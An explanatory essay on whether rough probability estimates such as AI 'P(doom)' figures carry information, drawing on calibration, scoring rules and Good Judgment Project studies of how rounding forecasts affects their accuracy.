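# Do rough probability estimates carry real information? Rounding studies, AI doom figures and policy

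## What would it mean for a rough probability to carry information?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers, executives and commentators share such figures in interviews and on social media, usually as round numbers such as 1%, 10% or 50%. Two people who give the same figure may have different catastrophes and time frames in mind, and there are no past cases to check either figure against. Psychologists and political scientists have spent years testing how accurately people estimate the probability of ordinary world events, and how much accuracy rounding removes. Whether a doom figure carries any information depends partly on what that research found and partly on what "information" means.

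The argument intensified in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values.) According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that he was speaking for himself, not the company. Within days, Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction by AI, that no field has a record of predicting one, and that a warning does not need a "made-up probability"; Shendruk (2026) complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's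 *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same criticism at greater length, arguing that a forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to work from can only "make up a number".

"Made up" can mean that nobody calculated the figure from data or a model, which is fair to say of Hubinger's 10%. It can also mean that the figure has no connection with its subject, so that a listener learns nothing from hearing 10% instead of 1% or 50%. People infer the second from the first, but that inference needs an argument. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, in Astral Codex Ten, offers the forecasting team Samotsvety as a counterexample. Its members arrive at a number such as 17% largely by judgement, and Alexander says that the events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time.

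A number of this sort is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something given what they know. Other probabilities are frequencies that anyone can count. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against doom figures, gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before the age of six. Another person could redo Graunt's sums, which nobody can do for Hubinger's estimate.

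A subjective probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Alexander asks for the chance of heads with a fair coin, with a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and with an unspecified process whose outcomes he has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing how. The answer is 50% each time. Similarly, someone who has studied a question for ten years and someone who has just heard of it can both say "about 10%", and a listener has to ask how much each of them knows.

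### Three claims

Someone who defends "about 10%" may be making any of three claims. The first is that knowing the figure helps a person make a better guess about what will happen. The second is that finer digits add information, so that 12% would be more informative than "about 10%". The third is that somebody should act differently at 10% than at 1%.

The philosopher Toby Ord presents his existential risk estimates as informative but imprecise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a caption to his table in which he asks readers to take each estimate as "the right order of magnitude" and possibly wrong by a factor of three either way. On that reading, 10% stands for anything from about 3% to 30%, so it doesn't differ meaningfully from 12%.

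A probability's extra digits can also carry information without being useful. Suppose a meteorologist can tell days with a 10% chance of rain from days with a 12% chance. Hardly anyone would take an umbrella at 12% but not at 10%.

A difference in probability can matter enormously even when the stated figures carry no signal. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They grant that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority for society, but they object that a government cannot learn from the available estimates whether it faces such a chance. The only implication among the three claims is that if the digits add information, the whole figure carries some. Showing that a figure carries signal does not show that its digits add information, and neither finding proves that anyone should act differently.

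Critics also object to different things. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook on intelligence work whose author asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". That is an objection to precision, and a study that rounds thousands of forecasts can answer it. Such a study does not answer Gold, who doubts that anyone's judgement about AI extinction is informative in the first place, though he allows that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs. Alexander defends all three claims within a few paragraphs: people who use probabilities often are well calibrated, a superforecaster's extra digit adds information, and a space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance. He may be right about all three, but he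 needs separate evidence for each.

A listener can learn about a speaker from their doom figure even when the figure is little evidence about AI. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay by a writer who puts the risk at about 80%, recommends asking for the figure for this reason. If an employee of an AI company answers "less than 1%", the writer concludes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments, and explains them. If the answer is 80%, they can go straight to discussing what the employee should do. The writer admits to being "widely uncalibrated", which does no harm when the figures only guide a conversation, but would if a government took the 80% as an estimate of the risk.

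### Calibration, discrimination and odds

Nobody can grade a single probability, because if a forecaster gives an event 10% and it happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, we can assess two properties.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other, and the difference matters when judging whether a rough probability is informative.

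Suppose it rains on one day in ten in a dry place. Forecaster A says 10% every morning, which is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the climate records. Forecaster B divides the days into two equal groups, says 1% for one and 19% for the other, and is right about both. B is calibrated and also discriminates between drier and wetter days. Forecaster C picks out the same two groups but says 30% and 60%. C is badly calibrated, but C's forecasts hold exactly as much information as B's, because anyone with C's record can translate "30%" into 1% and "60%" into 19%. That translation needs a record, and none exists for human extinction, so a listener cannot correct a doom figure this way even if the person who gave it is good at telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

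One formula separates the two properties. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sorts the forecasts into bins and splits the score into parts, which look like this when low scores are good:

Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − f)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²

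Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the overall frequency of the event, Nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, qₖ is the probability stated for that bin and fₖ is the frequency of the event in that bin. The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second term lowers the score for discrimination, and the third raises it for poor calibration. In the dry place the first term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is A's score. Discrimination lowers B's score by 0.0081, to 0.0819. C gets the same reduction, but poor calibration adds 0.1261, which brings the score to 0.208. This is far worse than A's score, even though A offers no information beyond the average.

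Percentage points are also a poor measure of differences between small risks. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds, so an observation that is 11 times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not moves a person from 1% to 10%. Moving from 10% to 50% takes an observation that is 9 times as likely if the danger is real, and moving from 50% to 60% takes one that is only 1.5 times as likely. Taking the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, 1% is −4.60, 10% is −2.20, 50% is 0 and 60% is 0.41. On this scale, the gap between 1% and 10% is about six times the gap between 50% and 60%, although it is smaller in percentage points.

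### What an error costs

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event 60% therefore scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not. The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With 60%, that is −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it does not. On both measures, scores nearer zero are better. The two differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet with.

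Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. They differ in how heavily they penalize inaccurate forecasts. If an event happens with frequency p and a forecaster always says q, the expected loss compared with saying p is (p − q)² under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

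| True frequency | Stated probability | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 12% | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

On average, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 50% for an event with a 60% chance slightly more than a forecast of 1% for an event with a 10% chance, but the logarithmic score penalizes the second error about seven times as much as the first. Rounding 12% to 10% adds little to the expected penalty under either rule.

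MacKay's account of the two rules explains the reversal. For small errors, the expected loss is half the squared error multiplied by a penalty factor. Under the Brier score the factor is 2 everywhere. Under the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)): about 4 at 60%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. A miss of a tenth of a percentage point therefore costs roughly nine times as much around 1% as around 10%. (The shortcut fails for a mistake as large as saying 1% for 10%, where it gives 0.045 nats instead of 0.144, because the factor climbs steeply on the way down.)

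Merkle and Steyvers's *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* builds on a result that ties the choice of rule to the decisions people make with a forecast. If people each act once a probability passes their own threshold, and those thresholds are spread between 0 and 100%, then someone who says 1% when the truth is 10% misleads only those whose thresholds lie between the two. Every proper scoring rule adds up such losses, but the rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 2% about thirteen times the weight of a threshold of 50%. For a person with one decision to make and a threshold of 30%, the difference between 1% and 10% would not change the decision, whatever either score shows.

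The choice of scoring rule can change who looks like a good forecaster. Merkle and Steyvers took ten people who had answered the same 21 questions about world events and ranked them by the Brier score and then by the logarithmic score. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. The person ranked third by the Brier score came last by the logarithmic score because they had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Ten people is a small group, though, and earlier researchers using other data had usually found that the popular scoring rules give similar results.

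How much rounding loses depends on the scoring rule or decision used to measure the loss. Rounding can even worsen scores under one rule and improve them under another. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all tournament forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, the Brier score got 3.4% worse on average and the logarithmic score got 1.1% better.

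## What happens to accuracy when forecasters' probabilities are rounded?

Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, or whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate in a given quarter. They entered a percentage and could change it until the question closed, on average 76 days later. Friedman and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 predictions in a year. That left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, all from 2011 to 2015.

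As an experiment, the project also chose some volunteers at random to work in teams, and some to receive an hour's training in topics such as cognitive biases and base rates (how often similar events have happened before). At the end of each year it called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and they generally kept outperforming everyone else in later years.

Intelligence agencies usually express uncertainty in words, and Friedman and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy they lose by doing so. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as good odds. Nobody can score such phrases for accuracy, because nobody knows whether an analyst with "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. Friedman and colleagues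 therefore started with numbers and rounded them until they were only as precise as the phrases. The forecasters in the tournament all gave numbers, so the study measures the accuracy lost by rounding existing numbers. It doesn't show how well people would have judged if they had thought in phrases from the start.

### The rounding

Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts by dividing the probability scale into bins and moving each forecast to the middle of its bin. They did this in four ways. One used two bins, with midpoints of 25% and 75%, which corresponds to phrases such as "we judge" that mean only that something is probably true. Another used three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence, with midpoints of about 17%, 50% and 83%.

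The other two schemes come from official lists of seven phrases for American intelligence analysts. The older list divides the scale equally, so its lowest category runs from 0 to about 14%, with a midpoint of 7%. The newer list, from 2015, has narrow categories at the ends and wider ones further in. Mellers's slides about the research, *Returns to Precision*, give the newer list's ranges as 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–45%, 45–55%, 55–80%, 80–95% and 95–99%.

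*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), a draft of the same study with fewer data, recounts a case that shows how much each rounding scheme discards. In spring 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for something more explicit, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. With two bins, both estimates become 75%, which removes the difference Obama asked about. With three bins they become 50% and 83%, and with seven equal bins 64% and 93%.

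A reader who knows that analysts usually mean a probability close to zero when they call something "remote" can make a better guess than the middle of the range. To allow for this, Friedman and colleagues also rounded forecasts to the average forecast in each bin. In the 2015 draft, this made the losses in accuracy smaller for most groups, but they remained statistically significant.

To measure the loss, they averaged a group's Brier scores on each question, did the same after rounding, and took the proportional change:

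rounding error = (score after rounding − original score) / original score

If rounding raises a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25%. The study then takes the mean and median of these errors across all the questions. Hundreds of people who answer the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the 888,328 forecasts are not independent tests. Treating each question as one observation leaves 380 observations, which makes it harder for a small loss of accuracy to reach statistical significance.

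### The losses

The table gives the mean for each group, with the median in brackets. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

| Group | Original Brier score | Seven official categories | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
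| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every group lost accuracy under every rounding scheme, so the textbook objection that finer numbers express nothing "beyond greater conviction" is wrong about these forecasts. Even the untrained volunteers who worked alone did 15% worse when their forecasts were rounded to "likely" or "unlikely". But most people lost very little accuracy with seven categories. An increase of 0.7% on a Brier score of 0.153 is about 0.001, while the gap between the average forecaster and the average superforecaster is 0.060. Asking a better forecaster therefore improves accuracy far more than asking an ordinary one for another digit.

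Some of the small losses are also statistically shaky. In the published article the mean loss of 1.9% with seven equal bins is not distinguishable from zero, although the median of 1.2% is. (Mellers's slides mark the 1.9% as significant.)

The official categories do less damage on average than seven equal bins because their narrow end categories change confident forecasts less. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0004. The official categories move the forecast to 3%, which scores 0.0009. Equal bins move it to 7.1%, which scores 0.0051, almost 13 times the original. But the official list has wide categories elsewhere, so forecasts of 22% and 44% fall in the same one. Friedman and colleagues found in the 2015 draft that the official categories worsened the score on 72% of questions, against 68% for seven equal bins. Two bins and three bins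 each worsened it on 86%.

On the remaining questions, rounding did no harm and sometimes helped. If forecasters are overconfident, events they rate at 98% happen less often than that, and rounding 98% down to 93% improves their scores whenever the event doesn't happen.

### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

Most of the superforecasters' 562% loss comes from dividing by very small numbers, which makes rounding look more harmful than it was. A forecast of 97% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.03² = 0.0009. With two bins, the forecast becomes 75% and scores 0.25² = 0.0625, about 69 times as much. The rounded forecast is still on the right side of 50%, and its score is far better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

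Looking only at the successes, where rounding multiplies the score by 69, exaggerates the damage. If the forecaster is calibrated, 3 in 100 such forecasts fail, and a failure scores 0.941 at 97% but only 0.5625 at 75%. Averaged over successes and failures, rounding multiplies the score by 2.7, from 0.029 to 0.078, which is still a serious loss.

The study calculates the percentage change in score for each question, then averages those percentages. Each question has only one outcome, so where nearly all the superforecasters were nearly certain and right, the original score was close to zero and rounding increased it by a very large percentage. Those questions pull the mean increase up to 562%, while the median is 142%. The 562% cannot describe the superforecasters' accuracy as a whole, because applying it to their average score of 0.093 would give 0.62, and even someone on the wrong side of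 every question would score only 0.5625 after rounding to two bins.

The medians are a better guide. The superforecasters' median score was 0.032, and adding the median loss of 142% brings it to about 0.077. Untrained people working alone had a median score of 0.162 without any rounding. This comparison is rough because the two superforecaster medians may not come from the same question, but it suggests that a superforecaster who could say only "likely" or "unlikely" would still beat an untrained volunteer who gave exact percentages.

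### Why a few categories keep most of the accuracy

Because the Brier score squares errors, small errors have little effect on it. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly across bins of width w. Rounding each one to the middle of its bin then worsens the score by w²/12 on average. That is 0.0208 with two equal bins, 0.0093 with three and 0.0017 with seven. Doubling the number of bins cuts this rounding error to a quarter, so the first few divisions of the scale remove most of it.

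Those three losses are 14%, 6% and 1% of the average score of 0.153. Friedman and colleagues measured mean losses about twice as large, at 31.4%, 11.8% and 1.9%. One reason is that easy questions affect the average. Another is that real forecasts are not spread evenly across the scale. About 19% of them were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding to two bins moves each of those by 25 percentage points, the most it can move any forecast.

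Rounding also reduced accuracy well away from the ends of the scale. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts in only one of the seven equal bins at a time. Between 43% and 56%, the mean loss was 1.3% for all forecasters and 1.8% for superforecasters. It rose to 2.3% and 7.0% between 29% and 42%, and to 4.3% and 16.2% between 15% and 28%. These three bins contain no near-certain forecasts that could inflate the percentages. Results for the lowest bin are mixed and depend on the scoring rule.

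### How many bins can a forecaster use?

Seven bins might be too few or too many for a given person, so Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on, testing at each step whether the rounded forecasts scored worse than the originals. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in score, so a few huge losses cannot decide the result. The threshold is the smallest number of bins at which the test no longer detects a loss of accuracy.

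They calculated it first for each question, using everyone's forecasts. The average over 375 questions was 6.1 bins, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and on 42% of questions it was more than seven. Region and topic explained little of this variation. In the 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues explained 61% of it by how much a question's daily estimates varied and how far its average estimate was from 50%.

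They also calculated a threshold for each person. The average superforecaster's threshold was 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. Ordinary forecasters had much lower thresholds. The simplest of the study's regressions gives about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and average accuracy who had never been a superforecaster, which is only slightly finer than a scale of low, medium and high.

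These thresholds partly reflect the number of forecasts tested, since a small loss is easier to detect in a thousand forecasts than in fifty. A threshold of 3.6 means that the test detected no loss beyond about four bins for that person, though there may have been a loss too small to detect.

### Who lost the most from rounding?

Friedman and colleagues found that accuracy was the strongest predictor of a high threshold, apart from being a superforecaster. A forecaster whose Brier score was one standard deviation better than average had a threshold about 1.6 bins higher. Accuracy does not automatically produce a high threshold, because a forecaster who was very good at separating likely events from unlikely ones but couldn't tell a 70% event from a 90% event would score well and lose little from rounding.

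Practice came next, at about 1.2 bins for each standard deviation in the number of questions answered. An hour of training added about 0.7 bins and working in a team about 0.4, even among people with equal Brier scores. The project assigned training and teams at random, so the difference can't be due to keen volunteers choosing the training. The practice result is harder to interpret, because people who answered more questions may have learned from it but also supplied more forecasts for the test. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

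People who revised their forecasts more often also tended to have higher thresholds, though not in every version of the analysis. The 2015 draft suggests why numbers may help with revising. An analyst who thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working, and then reads a mildly encouraging report, can move to 32%. The official phrases are too coarse to express that change, so an analyst who uses them has to keep a mental tally of such reports until they add up to a new category.

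Education, numeracy, a test of abstract reasoning, a test of resisting misleading intuitions, and two questionnaires about thinking style were almost no help in predicting how much accuracy a forecaster lost to rounding. The full model explained about 45% of the variation, and leaving out all six measures reduced that by only 0.2 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues conclude that organizations can teach people to make finer distinctions and don't need to hire mathematicians.

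That conclusion needs qualifying because the regressions compare people with the same Brier score. If education or numeracy makes people more accurate, the benefit appears as an effect of accuracy. In the 2015 draft, every attribute correlated with the threshold in the expected direction before any controls, though some correlations were much weaker than others. The participants were also volunteers willing to make dozens of predictions about world politics, and more than half had postgraduate training, so the results are little evidence of how an uninterested person would do.

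Some volunteers mostly used multiples of ten, while others preferred numbers such as 37%. In the published study, the second group did not have higher thresholds than equally accurate people in the first. The draft had reported a small advantage for the second group, but it disappeared in the larger data set. Superforecasters could make fine distinctions, but using exact-looking numbers did not by itself show that a forecaster had the same ability.

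### The earlier rounding test

The better-known claim that superforecasters' extra digits matter comes from another Good Judgment Project paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Mellers, Stone and colleagues rounded forecasts from superforecasters and two other groups of participants to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33, then checked whether Brier scores got significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 made the superforecasters less accurate but had no detectable effect on the other two groups, who lost accuracy only when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 0.33.

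Lewis (2023) notes in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that superforecasters showed no significant loss of accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 0.05. The test therefore only partly supports Scott Alexander's claim about a superforecaster's extra digit. It is evidence that a superforecaster who says 15% means something different from one who says 10% or 20%, but not that 12% differs from 13%.

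Lewis compares this test with the larger study and points out that even mediocre forecasters have significantly worse scores when their probabilities are rounded into seven bins. This is compatible with the finding that they lost nothing when rounded to the nearest 0.10, because that rounding is finer and leaves eleven possible values, from 0 to 100%. The next coarser rounding that Mellers and colleagues tested, to the nearest 0.33, leaves four. The larger study also had more questions and so could detect smaller losses. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the loss was large. For untrained people working alone, the mean loss with seven bins was half of one percent.

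The two methods also treat extreme forecasts differently. Rounding to the nearest 0.33 turns 10% into 0, which makes the forecast more confident, whereas using three equal bins turns it into 17%, which makes it less confident. The accuracy losses from the two methods therefore measure different things.

Many participants had also rounded their own forecasts. In the larger data set, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another 25% were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest ten points would therefore leave about half of all forecasts unchanged.

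### Tests on other forecasts

*Precision of sets of forecasts*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, reports smaller and less formal tests using records from the Good Judgment Project and two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Its author objects that rounding can improve a forecast by luck. For example, rounding a 75% forecast in steps of 0.3 on the log-odds scale moves it to 77%. If the event happens, the logarithmic score improves from −0.29 to −0.26, although the forecaster has no new information. These chance effects cancel out in a large data set, but in a small one they make the scores fluctuate as the rounding gets coarser.

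The essay proposes adding random noise to the log-odds instead, and finding how much it takes to make the logarithmic score noticeably worse. The more finely tuned the forecasts are, the less noise this should take. By this measure, the Metaculus forecasts were more finely tuned than the Good Judgment ones, and those from PredictionBook were close to Metaculus. Within the Good Judgment data, prices from prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) were more finely tuned than the forecasts people typed in. More accurate sets of forecasts were nearly always more finely tuned, which matches the pattern among individuals in the tournament. The method is only a sketch: the threshold for "noticeably worse" is arbitrary, and different ways of searching for the point where the score reaches it gave different answers on small data sets.

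*Rounding behaviour of professional macro forecasters* examines how American professionals round their own forecasts, including the probability that the economy will shrink in the current quarter. More than half of those probabilities are multiples of ten, and rounding is associated with lower accuracy. Less accurate forecasters may simply round more, so this doesn't show that rounding caused the errors. Friedman and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing each forecast with a rounded copy of itself.

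## Are digits that fail a rounding test only noise?

When Mellers and colleagues rounded ordinary volunteers' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points, they found no detectable loss of accuracy. Whether this shows that the second digit of such a forecast is meaningless depends on how the forecaster arrives at the number.

One possibility is that the forecaster can tell apart only a few levels of probability, such as multiples of 10%. When she says 12%, she means the 10% level, and the 2 is arbitrary. Events she puts at 8%, 10% and 12% all happen equally often, and the frequency jumps only when she moves to the next level. Rounding her forecasts to the nearest 10% removes the arbitrary variation, so her score improves slightly. Her score gets worse only if the rounding is coarse enough to merge levels she can tell apart.

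Alternatively, she may have no levels. In that case, her estimate is a judgement based on what she knows plus a random error of any size. Events she puts at 12% happen slightly more often than events she puts at 11%, though nobody has enough cases to detect the difference. Even fine rounding discards a little information, and the loss grows steadily as the rounding gets coarser.

### Losses too small to detect

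Lewis argues that error is continuous, so even slight rounding loses some accuracy. When a test finds no significant loss, he thinks a small, undetected loss is a better explanation than a loss of exactly zero. The measured losses are larger for coarser rounding and for more skilled forecasters, as they should be if everyone loses something. Untrained forecasters have less accuracy to lose, so a test is more likely to miss their loss. He predicts that they too would score slightly worse after rounding to the nearest ten or even five percentage points.

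Some arithmetic supports him. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no levels, whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, rounding to the nearest ten points worsens the Brier score by about 0.0008 on average. But the effect on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.024, because rounding up helps if the event happens and hurts if it doesn't. A conventional significance test would need about 3,100 unrelated questions to have an even chance of detecting the loss. It would need about 12,300 for rounding to the nearest five points, and only about 280 for rounding to three equal bins.

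Friedman and colleagues had an average of 485 forecasts per person. With that many independent forecasts, this ideal forecaster's loss from rounding would be hard to detect with more than about four bins. In their simplest regression, the threshold for an ordinary forecaster was 3.6 bins. The match is partly luck, since many of the 485 were updates on the same question and the study used a different test. Still, a forecaster with no levels could easily have produced a threshold that low.

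Lewis also finds the levels implausible. They would often have to be evenly spaced on the percentage scale and the same for different people, and they would have to become more numerous as a person got better at forecasting. Errors that shrink with skill are a simpler explanation. Even someone who did think in levels could say 12% because she can't decide between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10%. Rounding her answer would remove the information about her doubt.

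Another of Lewis's arguments is weaker. Superforecasters often give numbers between the multiples of five, and he says that this habit would hurt their scores if they could distinguish only steps of five points. But the penalty would be too small for anyone to notice and drop the habit. Arbitrary variation of up to 2.5 points either way adds about 0.0002 to a Brier score, and the average superforecaster's score was 0.093.

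### Information and noise in the same digit

Lewis goes further and says that rounding should never reliably improve forecasts that contain signal. That is true of the information in them, but rounding can still improve their scores by removing a digit that carries some information, if the random part of that digit is larger than the informative part.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. In one example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen the first flip says 50% after heads and 0 after tails. Her forecasts vary only because she has information. Another forecaster sees the first flip and an unrelated flip, which he mistakes for the second. He says 100% if both are heads and 0 otherwise.

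When he says 100%, two heads come up half the time, and when he says 0%, they come up one time in six. Anyone who took his forecasts literally would do better to ignore them, because his Brier score is 0.25 and always saying 25% would get a better score of 0.1875. But his forecasts are informative, because someone who knew his record could read his 100% as 50% and his 0% as 17%, and would score 0.167.

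In this example, information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Noise is the remaining variance in the forecasts. The second forecaster has 0.0625 of information and 0.125 of noise. Bias, the third part of the model, is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, and he has none.

The same can happen in the last digit of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster answers 2,000 questions. Half of the events have a 6% chance of happening and half have a 14% chance. She says 8% for events she thinks are in the less likely half and 12% for the rest. Rounding turns both into 10%. The table shows what happens if she sorts 75%, 60% or 50% of the events correctly.

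| Sorted correctly | Frequency when she says 8% | Frequency when she says 12% | Information | Noise | Brier score, unrounded | Brier score, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 0.00040 | 0 | 0.08960 | 0.09000 |
| 60% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 0.00016 | 0.00024 | 0.09008 | 0.09000 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0.00040 | 0.09040 | 0.09000 |

At 50% she is guessing, and her digits are as arbitrary as those of a forecaster who thinks in levels. At 75% her digits are exactly right, but rounding worsens her score by only 0.0004. She would need about 3,500 questions for an even chance of detecting that difference, so a test on her 2,000 would probably miss it.

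At 60%, the events she puts at 12% happen more often than those she puts at 8%, yet rounding still improves her score. In each row, the loss from rounding equals information minus noise. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe give the general form of this result in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. When a bin contains different forecasts, the usual breakdown of the Brier score needs two more terms, one for the variance of the forecasts within bins and one for their covariance with outcomes.

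A rounding test can therefore show no loss, or even a gain, when it removes informative digits. Rounding also isn't the best way to treat noisy digits. If the 60% forecaster moved her 8% up to 9.2% and her 12% down to 10.8%, she would score 0.08994, better than her original or rounded numbers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests on AI forecasting bots, recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Among the winning bots, those whose developers capped extreme predictions also tended to do better, even though capping removes detail.

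Noisy digits are more useful when many people supply them. If 100 forecasters each sort events correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all round their estimates to 10%, the average is 10% for every event. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Real forecasters read the same news and share some mistakes, so a real crowd would gain less than this hypothetical one.

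Satopää and colleagues also estimated information and noise in the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. In their full model, an event happens if everything relevant to it adds up to more than zero on a hidden scale. Each forecaster sees part of this evidence, mixed with irrelevant signals. Complete information counts as 1. Untrained people working alone scored 0.33 for information and 1.01 for noise, while superforecasters scored 0.60 and 0.28. Lower noise explained about half of the superforecasters' advantage, and better information about a sixth.

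The untrained forecasters thus had three times as much noise as information. In the model, if forecasters with information γ and noise δ knew how noisy their forecasts were and corrected for it, they would do as well as noise-free forecasters with information γ²/(γ + δ). That is about 0.41 for the superforecasters and 0.08 for the untrained forecasters, so an amateur's estimate is a weak signal but still better than nothing.

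These figures can't show whether people think in levels, because the model assumes continuous error. They also describe the noise in whole estimates, so they don't show how much of it is in the second digit.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

The LessWrong essay's noise test adds a random number, drawn from a range centred on zero, to each forecast's log-odds. It averages the logarithmic score over several draws and finds how wide the range must be for that average to change by 0.01. A narrower range counts as finer tuning.

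The width was 1.19 for Metaculus, 1.32 for PredictionBook, and, in the Good Judgment data, 1.28 for the prediction markets and 1.50 for the forecasts people typed in. The essay gives these widths in bits, but its worked example uses natural logarithms. On that scale, a width of 1.19 means the noise can move a 10% forecast to between about 6% and 17%.

One reader objected that a set of forecasts has no single level of precision, because the measured level depends on the scoring rule. Forecasts might be perfectly calibrated between 1% and 99% but terrible outside that range. The reader expected the logarithmic score to rate such forecasts' precision as poor and the Brier score to rate it as excellent.

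The scoring rule causes an even bigger problem here. If L is the log-odds of a forecast and o is the outcome (1 or 0), then:

logarithmic score = o × L − ln(1 + e^L)

Only the first term depends on the outcome. Noise that averages zero leaves that term unchanged on average, so the whole expected loss comes from the second term and would be the same if every outcome in the data set were reversed.

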